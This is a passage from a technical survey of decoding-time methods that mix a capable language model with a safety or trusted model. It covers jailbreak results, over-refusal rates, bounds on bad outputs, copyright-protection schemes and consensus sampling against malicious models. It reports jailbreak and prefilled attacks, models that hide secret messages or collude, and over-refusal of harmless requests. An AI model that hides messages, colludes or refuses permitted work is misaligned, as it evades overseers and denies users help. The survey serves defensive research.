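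At each mixed step, the program takes the safety model's 50 most likely tokens and looks up the text of each in the steered model's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, the program averages the two models' probabilities for it, usually with equal weights. If the text splits into several tokens, the program drops it, which happens to about 12% of tokens when the models come from different families. This method is simpler but cruder than the byte-level conversion in the last section. The program builds three different six-token openings, the steered model completes each one alone, and a small judge model chooses the safest result.

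The table shows results, in per cent, before and after mixing in the safety-tuned model. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot". Each benchmark's own judge model scores harmful compliance.

| Steered model | AdvBench refusals | AdvBench harmful | WildJailbreak refusals | WildJailbreak harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 → 94.4 | 47.5 → 1.7 | 13.3 → 19.7 | 78.5 → 69.9 |
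| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 → 91.7 | 40.8 → 1.0 | 14.1 → 16.2 | 77.5 → 72.9 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 → 94.8 | 21.5 → 1.9 | 42.7 → 33.2 | 56.8 → 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.2 → 80.6 | 53.1 → 8.7 | 11.5 → 15.0 | 80.8 → 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 → 95.8 | 4.4 → 0.6 | 16.1 → 20.9 | 72.4 → 67.4 |

On AdvBench's short, direct requests, refusals rose by 51 to 77 points for MedLlama and Llama-3.1-8B. On WildJailbreak, where harmful requests come in longer and more elaborate prompts, they rose by only 2 to 6 points for the same two models. Finance-Llama refused less often than before. Chawla and colleagues attribute this drop to refusals worded differently from those on their list, but the judge also found slightly more harmful answers.

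The AlignBeam paper attributes the weak WildJailbreak results to mixing only a short opening of the response, since the harmful content can come later. The safety model may also comply with many of these prompts itself, in which case longer mixing would not help. One result supports the second explanation. Applying AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training, raised harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 37.8% to 48.0%, so a safety model that refuses less reliably than the model it steers can make that model less safe.

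With six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math often produced a refusal phrase followed by the harmful content. It had been trained to solve what the user asks, and its training did little to teach it what should follow "I cannot help with that." Extending the mixing to 20 tokens made this less common but did not stop it. A phrase list counts such an answer as a refusal, so the judge's figures are more reliable here. The phrase list can also miss safe answers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safety model, it found refusals in only 7% of AdvBench answers, although the judge rated 99.6% of them harmless.

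Most of the benefit comes from mixing the first few tokens. In a separate run on Llama-3.1-8B with a higher weight on the safety model, mixing only the first three tokens raised AdvBench refusals from 17.5% to 92.7%, and mixing the first 20 raised them to 97.3%. Going from three tokens to 20 also raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, from 22.7% to 32.4%.

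At the usual settings, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10% to 26% on the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. Llama Guard, a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts, was stricter on both AdvBench, where it blocked 99.4% of requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, where it blocked 34.5%.

Chawla and colleagues report that AlignBeam barely affects performance on ordinary tasks. DeepSeek-Math's GSM8K accuracy went from 77.0% to 76.6%, and MedLlama's accuracy on medical exam questions went from 13.1% to 12.7%. However, they ran these tests with a single opening, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the safety model, so the figures do not measure how the safer configuration affects ordinary tasks. MedLlama also scored below chance without AlignBeam, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The safer configuration takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long per answer as the steered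 model alone.

They also compared AlignBeam with proxy-tuning, the product from the last section that combines a large model with a pair of small ones, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its chat version. On HarmBench's standard requests, harmful compliance fell from 52.7% to 11.4% with proxy-tuning, 12.6% with SafeDecoding and 1.8% with AlignBeam. On WildJailbreak, compliance stayed between 64% and 69% with all three methods. The kind of prompt evidently mattered more than whether a method multiplied or averaged the distributions.

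### Refusing too much and too little

Shen and colleagues tested SafeDecoding and the speculative method on three chat models of increasing strength. All figures are percentages. FalseReject contains harmless requests that look harmful, so higher is better in that column.

| Model and method | PAIR, harmful | Prefilled, harmful | FalseReject, helpful | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76 | 67.3 | 79.2 | 21.5 |
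| with SafeDecoding | 4 | 67.3 | 49.9 | 10.5 |
| with speculative method | 28 | 32.1 | 66.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 49.4 | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| with SafeDecoding | 8 | 46.1 | 29.7 | 68.7 |
| with speculative method | 4 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26 | 2.7 | 60.0 | 93.2 |
| with SafeDecoding | 16 | 13.3 | 49.9 | 82.3 |
| with speculative method | 22 | 0.9 | 46.1 | 93.3 |

The gains shrink as the base model gets safer. On Qwen3, SafeDecoding made prefilled attacks more successful and lowered the mathematics score by 11 points. The speculative method did not lower that score and made the model slightly safer, but it also led to fewer helpful answers to harmless requests.

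Shen and colleagues also varied the mixing weight on its own and found no fixed value that gave both high safety and high usefulness, so they propose a gate. Before answering, the base model rates the risk of the prompt, and the program uses that rating to set the weight to 0.9 or 0.1. During the answer, the program keeps a running total of how far the two models' distributions differ, counting older differences less, and mixes only when the total crosses a threshold. On Vicuna, the gate reduced harmful compliance to 6% on PAIR and 3.9% with prefilled text, while GSM8K accuracy was 17.8%. On Qwen3, it reduced PAIR compliance to 8% without hurting mathematics performance, but helpful answers on FalseReject fell to 45.1%.

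Over-refusal is also hard to measure consistently. For Llama 2 7B with SafeDecoding on XSTest, Wang and colleagues found a false refusal rate of 28.4% when a language model judged the answers and 65.6% when the answers were checked against a list of phrases. Banerjee and colleagues report 80.3%. Some answers counted as refusals may apologize or give a warning and then help anyway. Comparisons are therefore safest within one paper and one scoring method.

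The tested models are weak by the standards of late 2026. Most have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. The largest, Llama-3.1-70B, refused 87.3% of AdvBench requests with AlignBeam, up from 16.4% without it, but it had no prior safety training. None of the experiments included today's leading models, which reason at length before they answer and carry out long tasks with tools. If a model reasons first, mixing only at the first few tokens might not control its answer, because those tokens belong to the reasoning. A small safety model may also misjudge requests that the large model understands better.

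### A bound on unnecessary intervention

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that, unlike the previous ones, limits how often it changes an answer that would have been safe anyway. The method replaces the safety model with a classifier that estimates *V*, the probability that the base model's finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. It removes every token that would bring *V* below a threshold *c* and samples from the rest in their original proportions. If *V* never falls below *c*, the answer is exactly what the base model would have written.

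Let *p* be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. If *V* is exact, the chance that the filter interferes with a safe answer is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\;\Big|\;\text{safe answer}\right]$$

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − *V*)/*V*, as the answer grows. Among answers that end safely, these odds stay the same on average from one token to the next. Because the odds are also never negative, Ville's inequality limits the chance that they ever reach *k* times their starting value to at most 1/*k*. For a prompt that the base model answers safely 95% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 would disturb at most 5.3% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 1.3%. A threshold of 0.5 gives no guarantee if the base model is safe only half the time, because the bound is then 100%.

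In practice, a small network estimates *V* from the model's internal activations, so the formula no longer applies directly. Einbinder and colleagues instead use a separate set of safe answers to set the threshold so that the rate of unnecessary intervention stays below a chosen limit. In tests with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the measured rate closely followed the limit.

The filter also raised the share of harmless answers on three sets of prompts, from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. A rival method that multiplies each token's probability by *e*^(λ*V*) reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. But in this comparison the filter was allowed to alter up to 45%, 85% and 65% of the answers that were already safe. A stricter limit would leave more of them unchanged but block less harm. Many altered answers may still be helpful, since removing a token often changes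 only the wording.

The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble those used to set the threshold. A filter calibrated on general conversation could interfere much more often in a pharmacy, where harmless questions about overdoses are common.

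## What does the product guarantee about the chance of a bad output?

The tests in the last section measured how often a mixture misbehaved on particular sets of prompts. A mathematical bound could also cover untested prompts. The geometric mixture has such a bound, which depends only on how likely each model is to produce a bad output and on the normalizer *Z*.

### A bound from Hölder's inequality

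Let *B* be any set of bad outputs, and write *p*(*B*) for the total probability that a model gives to the outputs in it. With a weight of *w* on the safety model and 1 − *w* on the base model, and *w* between 0 and 1, the mixture satisfies

$$P(B) \;\le\; \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(B)^{w}\;p_{\text{base}}(B)^{1-w}}{Z}$$

This is Hölder's inequality. To prove it, for each bad output *y*, let *a* be its share of *p*_safe(*B*) and *b* its share of *p*_base(*B*). A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean, so *a^w b*^(1−*w*) is at most *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. Each model's shares add up to 1 over *B*, so the sum of *a^w b*^(1−*w*) over *B* is at most 1. Multiplying this sum by *p*_safe(*B*)^*w* *p*_base(*B*)^(1−*w*) and dividing by *Z* gives the bound.

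In the three-token example, "Sure" is the only bad output, and the bound is exact. The safety model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1% and the mixture gives it 3.1%, about 31 times as much. A factor of about 22 comes from the base model, which gives "Sure" a much higher probability than the safety model does, and a factor of 1.37 comes from dividing by *Z*. A weight of 0.9 on the safety model would lower the mixture's probability of "Sure" to 0.2%.

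When *B* contains several outputs, the mixture's chance of a bad output can be lower than the bound. Suppose the base model gives two bad outputs probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, and the safety model gives them 0.0001 and 0.0009. The totals are again 0.50 and 0.001, but the product before normalization is 0.010 instead of 0.022 because the two models assign more probability to different outputs.

With equal weights, the bound is proportional to the square root of the safety model's risk. To make the bound ten times smaller by changing only the safety model, a developer would have to reduce that model's risk by a factor of 100.

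### Disagreement about harmless outputs

*Z* falls towards 0 as the models diverge, however they differ. For example, one model might answer in English and the other in French, while each gives the same insult a probability of 1%.

| Token | English model | French model | Geometric mixture | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9899 | 0.0001 | 0.333 | 0.495 |
| Oui | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.333 | 0.495 |
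| Insult | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.334 | 0.010 |

Before normalization, the product gives the insult 0.01, the same as each model does. But each model nearly rules out the other's harmless answer, so *Z* is only 0.03, and dividing by it raises the insult's probability to a third. The product is therefore about 33 times as likely as either model to produce the insult. A plain average is never more likely to produce a bad output than the riskier model is, so in this one respect averaging is safer than multiplying.

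A developer can easily detect this kind of failure by computing *Z* exactly at each token. A low *Z* means that the bound has become weak, but the output may still be good.

### Negative weights

The bound fails when one weight is negative. If the weights still add up to 1, Hölder's inequality reverses, as a lemma in *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) shows for sums of this kind. The expression that was an upper bound on the unnormalized probability of *B* becomes a lower bound.

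Extrapolation can make a bad output more likely. Suppose the safety model has weight 2 and the base model has weight −1, and the three-token example gains a second bad output. The safety model assigns "Sure" and the new output probabilities of 0.0005 each, while the base model assigns them 0.50 and 0.000001. The new output's weight in the mixture is the square of its safety-model probability divided by its base-model probability, which is 0.25. After normalization, the mixture produces a bad output about 11% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the safety model. Extrapolation nearly eliminates "Sure", but it promotes the new output because the base model assigns it an even lower probability than the safety model does.

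DExperts has the same weakness, because it divides by the anti-expert's probabilities. An anti-expert trained on insults might give a very low probability to polite instructions for a crime. If the expert gives them a somewhat higher probability, the ratio makes them more likely. DExperts' truncation removes tokens with low probability under the base model, but it doesn't limit the ratio for the remaining tokens, so a guarantee would need a separate limit.

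### Near access-freeness

The best-developed guarantees of this type concern copying. A language model can memorize and reproduce passages from its training data, which may infringe copyright. In the United States, a copyright holder who sues must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) turned the idea of access into a mathematical condition in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*.

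For each protected work *C*, let safe_*C* be a model trained without *C*. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free, or *k*-NAF, if for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution lies within a divergence *k* of safe_*C*'s. In the stricter version, the divergence is the largest value of log(*p*(*y*)/safe_*C*(*y*)) over all outputs *y*. No output can then be more than *e^k* times as likely as under the safe model, so for any set of outputs *B*,

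$$p(B) \le e^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(B)$$

Let *B* be all outputs substantially similar to a work *C*. A model trained without *C* would reproduce it only by accident, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the length of *C*. Copying could therefore remain very unlikely even with a fairly large *k*. But if the prompt already contains *C* and asks the model to repeat it, even the safe model would copy it.

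The looser version uses ordinary KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two models and so can stay low even if the model occasionally copies a work. Suppose a model behaves like the safe model 99% of the time and otherwise recites a work to which the safe model gives a probability of *e*^−100. Its divergence from the safe model is only about 0.94 nats, yet it copies the work in one answer out of a hundred. Vyas and colleagues therefore also require the logarithm of the ratio to stay close to its average, except with a small probability δ. The bound on the probability of copying then grows by δ.

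### Two models trained on separate data

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impossibly expensive. Vyas and colleagues need only two models. They split the training data in half so that each protected work appears in at most one half, and train one model on each. For any protected work, at least one of the models, *q*₁ or *q*₂, has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. The algorithm does not need to know which one, because its output stays close to both:

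$$p(y) = \frac{\sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)}}{Z}$$

This is the geometric mixture with equal weights. The identity that proved the compromise theorem in the second section, with *P* set to the mixture and an importance of 1 on each model, gives the sum of its two divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_1)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_2) = -2\log Z$$

Neither divergence can be negative, so each is at most −2 log *Z*.

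Vyas and colleagues illustrate the effect with two models that each output a different memorized work half the time and otherwise agree completely. Each work has zero probability under one of the models, so the product never outputs either work and keeps only what both models learned. If a work appears in at most *m* training items, splitting the data into *m* + 1 separate parts and training one model on each is enough to ensure that at least one model was not trained on the work.

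One test of the method used pairs of language models trained on separate parts of C4, a collection of web text, and combined them token by token. For models with 350 million parameters, the product's average loss per token was 3.13, slightly better than the original models' 3.20. The product's average divergence from the farther of the two models was 1.7% of the entropy, which measures how unpredictable each token is. But these averages come from typical text. The divergence can be much larger where one model has memorized a passage and the other has not, which is where copying happens.

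### The minimum rule

As an alternative to the product, Vyas and colleagues propose the minimum rule from the second section:

$$p(y) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y),\,q_2(y)\}}{Z_{\min}}, \qquad Z_{\min} = 1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The minimum never exceeds either model's probability, so *p*(*B*) is at most safe_*C*(*B*)/(1 − TV). This bound holds for every output, without the extra condition that the KL version needs. The model that memorized the work affects the bound only through the normalizer, 1 − TV.

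The difference matters most for very unlikely outputs. In the example of two models that each recite a memorized work half the time, suppose each gives the other's work a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of zero. The minimum rule then produces a given work with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹², while the product does so with probability about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is roughly 700,000 times as large.

The minimum rule loses more probability before rescaling than the product does, because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. In the C4 test, its loss was 3.16, slightly worse than the product's but better than the original models'.

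Vyas and colleagues offer a third algorithm for whole texts, where *Z* is impractical to compute. It draws a complete output from any model, such as one trained on all the data, and accepts it only if the output is at most *e^k* times as likely under that model as under each safe model. Otherwise it draws again. If it accepts a share ν of its draws, the resulting model is near access-free with a bound of *k* + log(1/ν).

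Researchers tested the filter on a model that generates small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to its training set. The filter rejected 3.5% of the model's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. The threshold was 500 bits (347 nats). A typical image of this kind carries about 7,680 bits, so the researchers estimate that even with a threshold this high, the bound puts the probability of an exact copy below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

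### How a near access-free model can still copy

The guarantee depends on *Z*, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) shows how badly it can fail when *Z* is tiny. Cohen constructs a training method that stores every work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. The trained model recites a stored work when given a matching description and otherwise answers like an ordinary model.

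Suppose two models are each trained on one half of the data, and the prompt describes a work in the first half. The first model puts all its probability on that work, while the second spreads its probability over every possible text. The minimum is zero everywhere except at the memorized work, where it equals the second model's tiny probability. Dividing by *Z* raises that to 1, so the combined model outputs the work every time, as does the product.

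This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their bound on *k* varies with the prompt and is too large on this prompt to guarantee anything.

Real models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a milder form of the problem can occur at a single token. Suppose a model that has memorized a passage gives the next word a probability of 0.999, a model that has not seen the passage gives it 0.01, and both divide their remaining probability among the other words in the same proportions. The product gives the memorized word 0.76. The minimum rule gives it 0.91, even though its bound is supposed to be stronger. Both results are closer to the more confident model's probability because that model gives every other word very little probability.

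Cohen's second objection applies even if *k* is small and the same for all prompts. The bound limits what one answer reveals, but the leaks add up over many answers. For example, a safe model might answer every prompt with a fair coin toss. A second model stores the training data as a string of ones and zeros, and when asked about a position, it tosses a coin slightly biased towards the correct digit. For any positive *k*, a small enough bias makes this model *k*-NAF. Yet a user who asks about each position many times and takes the majority answer can recover the whole dataset with a probability above 99%.

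Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Cohen also discusses some experimental evidence of weakness, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models protected by a version of the filtering algorithm. Prompting with a training image's original caption produced a copy 0.40% of the time, and repeating the attempt and keeping the closest match raised this to 13.64%. Optimized prompts raised these rates to 8.52% and 77.36%. But the attacked system accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the original theorem does not directly cover it.

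Lawyers have also objected to the legal premise. Cohen reports, and agrees with, an argument by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that the same text could have arisen without access to it. On this view, a low *k* is no defence once a copy has appeared, so the method can help only by making similar outputs rarer.

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with a model, including many prompts in a row. It compares the user's risk of copying with the risk in a "clean room", where the model never saw the work. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one training item can affect the model, gives such a guarantee if each protected work influences at most one item in the data. Cohen considers data that meets this condition feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items, but hopeless for training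 a large model from scratch. But with 200,000 protected works and a privacy parameter of ε = 5, the guarantee only limits the user's total risk to about 30 million times the clean-room risk.

### Measuring the bound in practice

To rely on near access-freeness, a developer has to know *k*, which Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found difficult to determine in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*. A program can compute the divergence exactly for one token, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so they estimated the KL divergence by sampling sentences and averaging the logarithm of the probability ratio. A sampled average can miss rare outputs with extreme ratios, and memorized passages may be among them. The estimates also grew with the length of the text.

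Lowering the filter's threshold did not reliably lower the bound. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold to 1, most of the bounds were still above 1. The bound is *k* + log(1/ν), and a stricter threshold *k* accepts a smaller fraction ν of outputs, which increases the second term. If the filter accepts only 5% of outputs at a threshold of 1 nat, the bound is 4 nats. The disagreement between the two safe models limits how far any threshold can lower the bound. Raising the sampling temperature did lower it, because both models become less certain, but high temperatures also make text less coherent. Anchored Decoding, a later method, instead sets the permitted distance from a trusted model in advance.

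The definition allows a different safe model for each work and each prompt, so a company with more resources could search for one that makes its *k* look small. Developers also have to decide whether a "work" is a chapter, a book or a whole series, and find every quotation and imitation of it in the training data. The guarantee does not protect a passage that appears in both halves of the data, because both models may have memorized it.

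Even so, the method reduced copying in practice. Chen and colleagues repeated 600 training samples 40 times each so that a model would memorize them, then prompted it with the first ten tokens of each sample. Combining two safe models token by token made the continuations differ more from the originals. In a separate test on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the combined model predicted the next word correctly 22.6% of the time, compared with 22.2% for a model trained on all the data. The protection did little harm to quality, although this was a very small model.

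### Abstaining instead of rescaling

Dividing by *Z* is necessary only if the program must always answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that lets it decline. The method takes several models, of which some number *s* are safe, and does not require knowing which ones. The others may be malicious. For example, a model might hide a secret message in an innocent-looking picture so that no inspection could reveal it.

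The program picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and looks up the probability that every model gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all the probabilities}}$$

If the program rejects the output, it tries again, up to *R* times, and then abstains. An output that is likely under only one model has a low numerator and a high denominator, so the program will probably reject it.

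The program guarantees that the chance of a bad output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In one round, it draws an output with probability equal to the denominator and accepts it with probability equal to the ratio above, so it returns that output with probability equal to the numerator. The numerator uses the lowest *s* probabilities for each output separately, so its sum over all bad outputs cannot exceed the average risk of any *s* models, including the safest. Over *R* rounds, the chance is at most *R* times as large. The bound contains no *Z* because the program abstains with the missing probability instead of redistributing it among the outputs.

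With two models and *s* = 1, the numerator is the smaller of the two probabilities, as in the minimum rule. In each round on Cohen's prompt, the program would return the memorized work with the second model's tiny probability and would otherwise abstain. In the three-token example, one round returns "Sure" with probability 0.001 and abstains 50% of the time. Five rounds reduce abstention to 3% and raise the probability of "Sure" to 0.0019.

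The same idea would work for the geometric mixture. A program could return each output with its unnormalized probability √(*q*₁*q*₂) and abstain with probability 1 − *Z*. The Hölder bound would then hold without division by *Z*. In the three-token example, the program would return "Sure" with probability 0.022 and abstain 27% of the time.

Abstention is rare only if the safe models overlap. The program abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*, where *Z* is now the sum of the numerator over all outputs. If two of three models are safe and share 20% of their probability, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^*R*, or 35% after ten rounds. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, because there are so many ways to word an answer. They expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other short answers.

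A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so their output distributions overlapped completely, and the malicious source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

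The guarantee also assumes that enough of the models are safe on the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues think this is more plausible for hidden backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than for jailbreaks, which often work on many models. As with near access-freeness, the bound covers one answer at a time, and the risk accumulates over repeated use.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, reliable consensus sampling, that never abstains. If all *R* rounds fail, the program chooses among the rejected outputs. This adds a term to the bound:

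$$P(B) \;\le\; R\,\mu(B) + (1-Z)^{R}\,\rho(B)$$

Here μ(*B*) is the average risk of the *s* safest models, and ρ(*B*) is the chance that the final choice is bad. The second term is small only if *Z* is reasonably large or the program makes very many attempts. If *Z* is 0.001 and *R* is 10, the program reaches the final step 99% of the time, so the guarantee is almost useless.

The paper tested both methods on simulated groups of models in which an attacker controls the unsafe ones. It reports a "safe rate", the share of runs that ended with a safe model's answer. The last column below is the remainder, the share that returned an unsafe model's answer. All figures are percentages.

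| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8 | 72.5 | 11.7 |
| Half the models unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
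| Unsafe models colluding | Reliable version | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

The successor is much more useful because it always answers and usually takes the answer from a safe model. But it returned an unsafe model's answer about twice as often as the original method in two of the three settings, and more than 1.5 times as often in the third. The paper calls the successor safer because it counts abstention as a failure. The original method is still the better choice when a wrong answer could do serious harm and abstaining would not.

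### Outputs that never quite disappear

None of the mixing rules so far reduces the probability of a bad output to zero if every model gives it some probability. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) state this as a general theorem in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call a method support-preserving if every output that was possible before remains possible afterwards. Such a method multiplies each output's probability by a positive factor, so a harmful output's probability stays above zero if it started above zero. The theorem applies to the geometric mixture with any finite weights, including negative ones, and to the reward training described in the second section.

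The theorem does not give the size of the remaining probability. A chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ would never matter in practice, but 3.1% would, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker using the three-token mixture would have about a 50% chance of getting "Sure" at least once in 22 attempts, and a 96% chance in 100 attempts. With the safety model alone, the chance in 100 attempts would be about 10%.

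The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that delete outputs. DExperts' truncation gives the discarded tokens a probability of exactly zero, and a program that always picks the most likely token would never choose "Sure" in the example. Deletion helps only if the program removes the right tokens, and it can remove good answers too.

Dutt and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a safety filter that can query the model only a limited number of times cannot eliminate harm either. In their experiments, the filter sampled up to 64 answers and returned the one with the lowest risk score. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42% with one sample to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion parameters, the corresponding rates were 24%, 12% and 9%.

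They interpret the slowing decline as a floor above zero, but the rates were still falling at the largest budget. The experiments also used keyword lists to classify answers as harmful, so some of the remaining harmful answers may be mislabelled. The claim applies only to filters that must return one of the model's answers. A filter that may refuse, as consensus sampling may, can always reach a rate of zero by refusing every request.

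## Can the mixture be held to a fixed distance from a trusted model?

With fixed mixing weights, the distance between the mixture and a trusted model depends on how much the models' predictions differ for a given prompt. A developer can instead set a limit on that distance and have the program choose new weights at every token to stay within it. The mixture can then stay close to the more capable model through most of a text and move towards the trusted one where the two differ sharply, as they do when one of them has memorized a passage.

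### Balancing two models

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) uses adaptive weights to fix a weakness in the equal-weight product of Vyas and colleagues. That product weights both models equally even when the text so far is much more likely under one than the other, which may mean that only one of them has memorized the passage.

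Their method, CP-Fuse, also uses two models trained on separate data. Write *s* for the text so far and *p(s)* for the probability that the program gave to it. For the next token, CP-Fuse looks at the following total for each model *i* and picks the distribution *P* that makes the larger of the two totals as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_i) + \log\frac{p(s)}{p_i(s)}$$

The solution is a geometric mixture, and the program finds its weights by trying a grid of values. The less likely the text so far is under one of the models, the more weight that model gets. If the imbalance is large enough, the next token comes from that model alone.

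In the memorized passage from the last section, one model gives each next word a probability of 0.999 and the other gives it 0.01. The equal-weight product gives each memorized word a probability of 0.76, so it writes three in a row 44% of the time. CP-Fuse gives the first word 0.60, the second 0.20 and the third 0.01, so it writes all three about 0.1% of the time.

To test this, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, training each model on 3,000 texts for 50 passes so that it memorized them. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of those texts. The table gives the length in characters of the longest exact match, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs. All figures are for texts in one half of the data.

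| Method | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorized the texts | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Equal-weight product | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| MemFree | 165 | 111 | 64 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model that never saw the texts | 43 | 42 | 26 |

CP-Fuse copied hardly more from the stories than a model that had never seen them. Its own stories were as fluent as those of the two original models, and giving it a longer piece of a memorized story to continue did not noticeably lengthen the exact matches. MemFree, a filter that blocks any sequence of ten tokens from the training data, often avoided an exact match only by adding a space or misspelling a word, which can break a program. MemFree solved 32% of the programming problems in APPS, while CP-Fuse solved 47% and the original models solved 42% and 43%.

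CP-Fuse needs two models of similar quality, each trained on one half of a dataset, with no protected text appearing in both halves, which rules out most existing models. It also minimizes the distance at every token, so a developer cannot accept slightly more risk in return for better text.

### Setting a budget

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. The base model can be any model, including one that has memorized copyrighted books. The safety model must be trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The researchers trained such a model, TinyComma 1.8B, and gave it the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 so that they could multiply the two models' output distributions directly.

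At each token, the program looks for the distribution closest to the base model that stays within a budget of *k_t* nats from the safety model:

$$\min_P\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_{\text{safe}})\le k_t$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on distance from the safety model and minimize KL(*P*‖*p*_base) + λ KL(*P*‖*p*_safe). This is the compromise problem from the second section, with an importance of 1 on the base model and λ on the safety model, so the answer is a geometric mixture:

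$$P(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p_{\text{safe}}(t)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\;p_{\text{base}}(t)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

If the base model is already within the budget, λ is zero and the token comes from the base model alone. Otherwise, the program finds the base model weight at which the mixture's distance from the safety model equals the budget. Only one weight does this, because the distance grows steadily as the weight rises from 0 to 1. The program searches with Newton's method, which improves a guess by following the slope of the curve. If a guess falls outside the range known to contain the answer, the program tries the middle of that range instead. The search takes at most 20 rounds and a short final check.

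The table shows the result for the three-token example from the first section.

| Budget, in nats | Weight on base model | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 2.76 or more | 1 | 0.50 |

Limiting the KL divergence at each token also limits it over the whole text. By the chain rule, the divergence between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If a text has at most 200 tokens and the divergence from the safety model is at most *k* nats at each, the divergence over whole texts is at most *K* = 200*k* nats.

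Spending the same amount on every token would be wasteful, since the two models agree about most tokens. The program therefore saves what it does not spend. It also subtracts a charge, the "prefix debt", for prompts that the base model seems to have memorized. The budget for the *n*th token is

$$\max\big(0,\; nk - \text{amount spent so far} - \text{debt}\big)$$

To calculate the debt, the program compares the two models' probabilities for each token of the prompt, then averages the log probability ratios of the five tokens that the base model favours most over the safety model. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt because the base model predicts it far better than the safety model does. With a debt of 6 nats and *k* = 1.5, the safety model would write the first four tokens alone. He and colleagues found that copying usually starts near the beginning of an answer, so the debt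 takes effect where it is most useful. The debt can only lower the total budget, so the guarantee still holds.

### Tests on novels and biographies

He and colleagues paired three base models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two safety models (TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B). In five of the six pairs, the two models had different vocabularies, so the program mixed their output distributions byte by byte.

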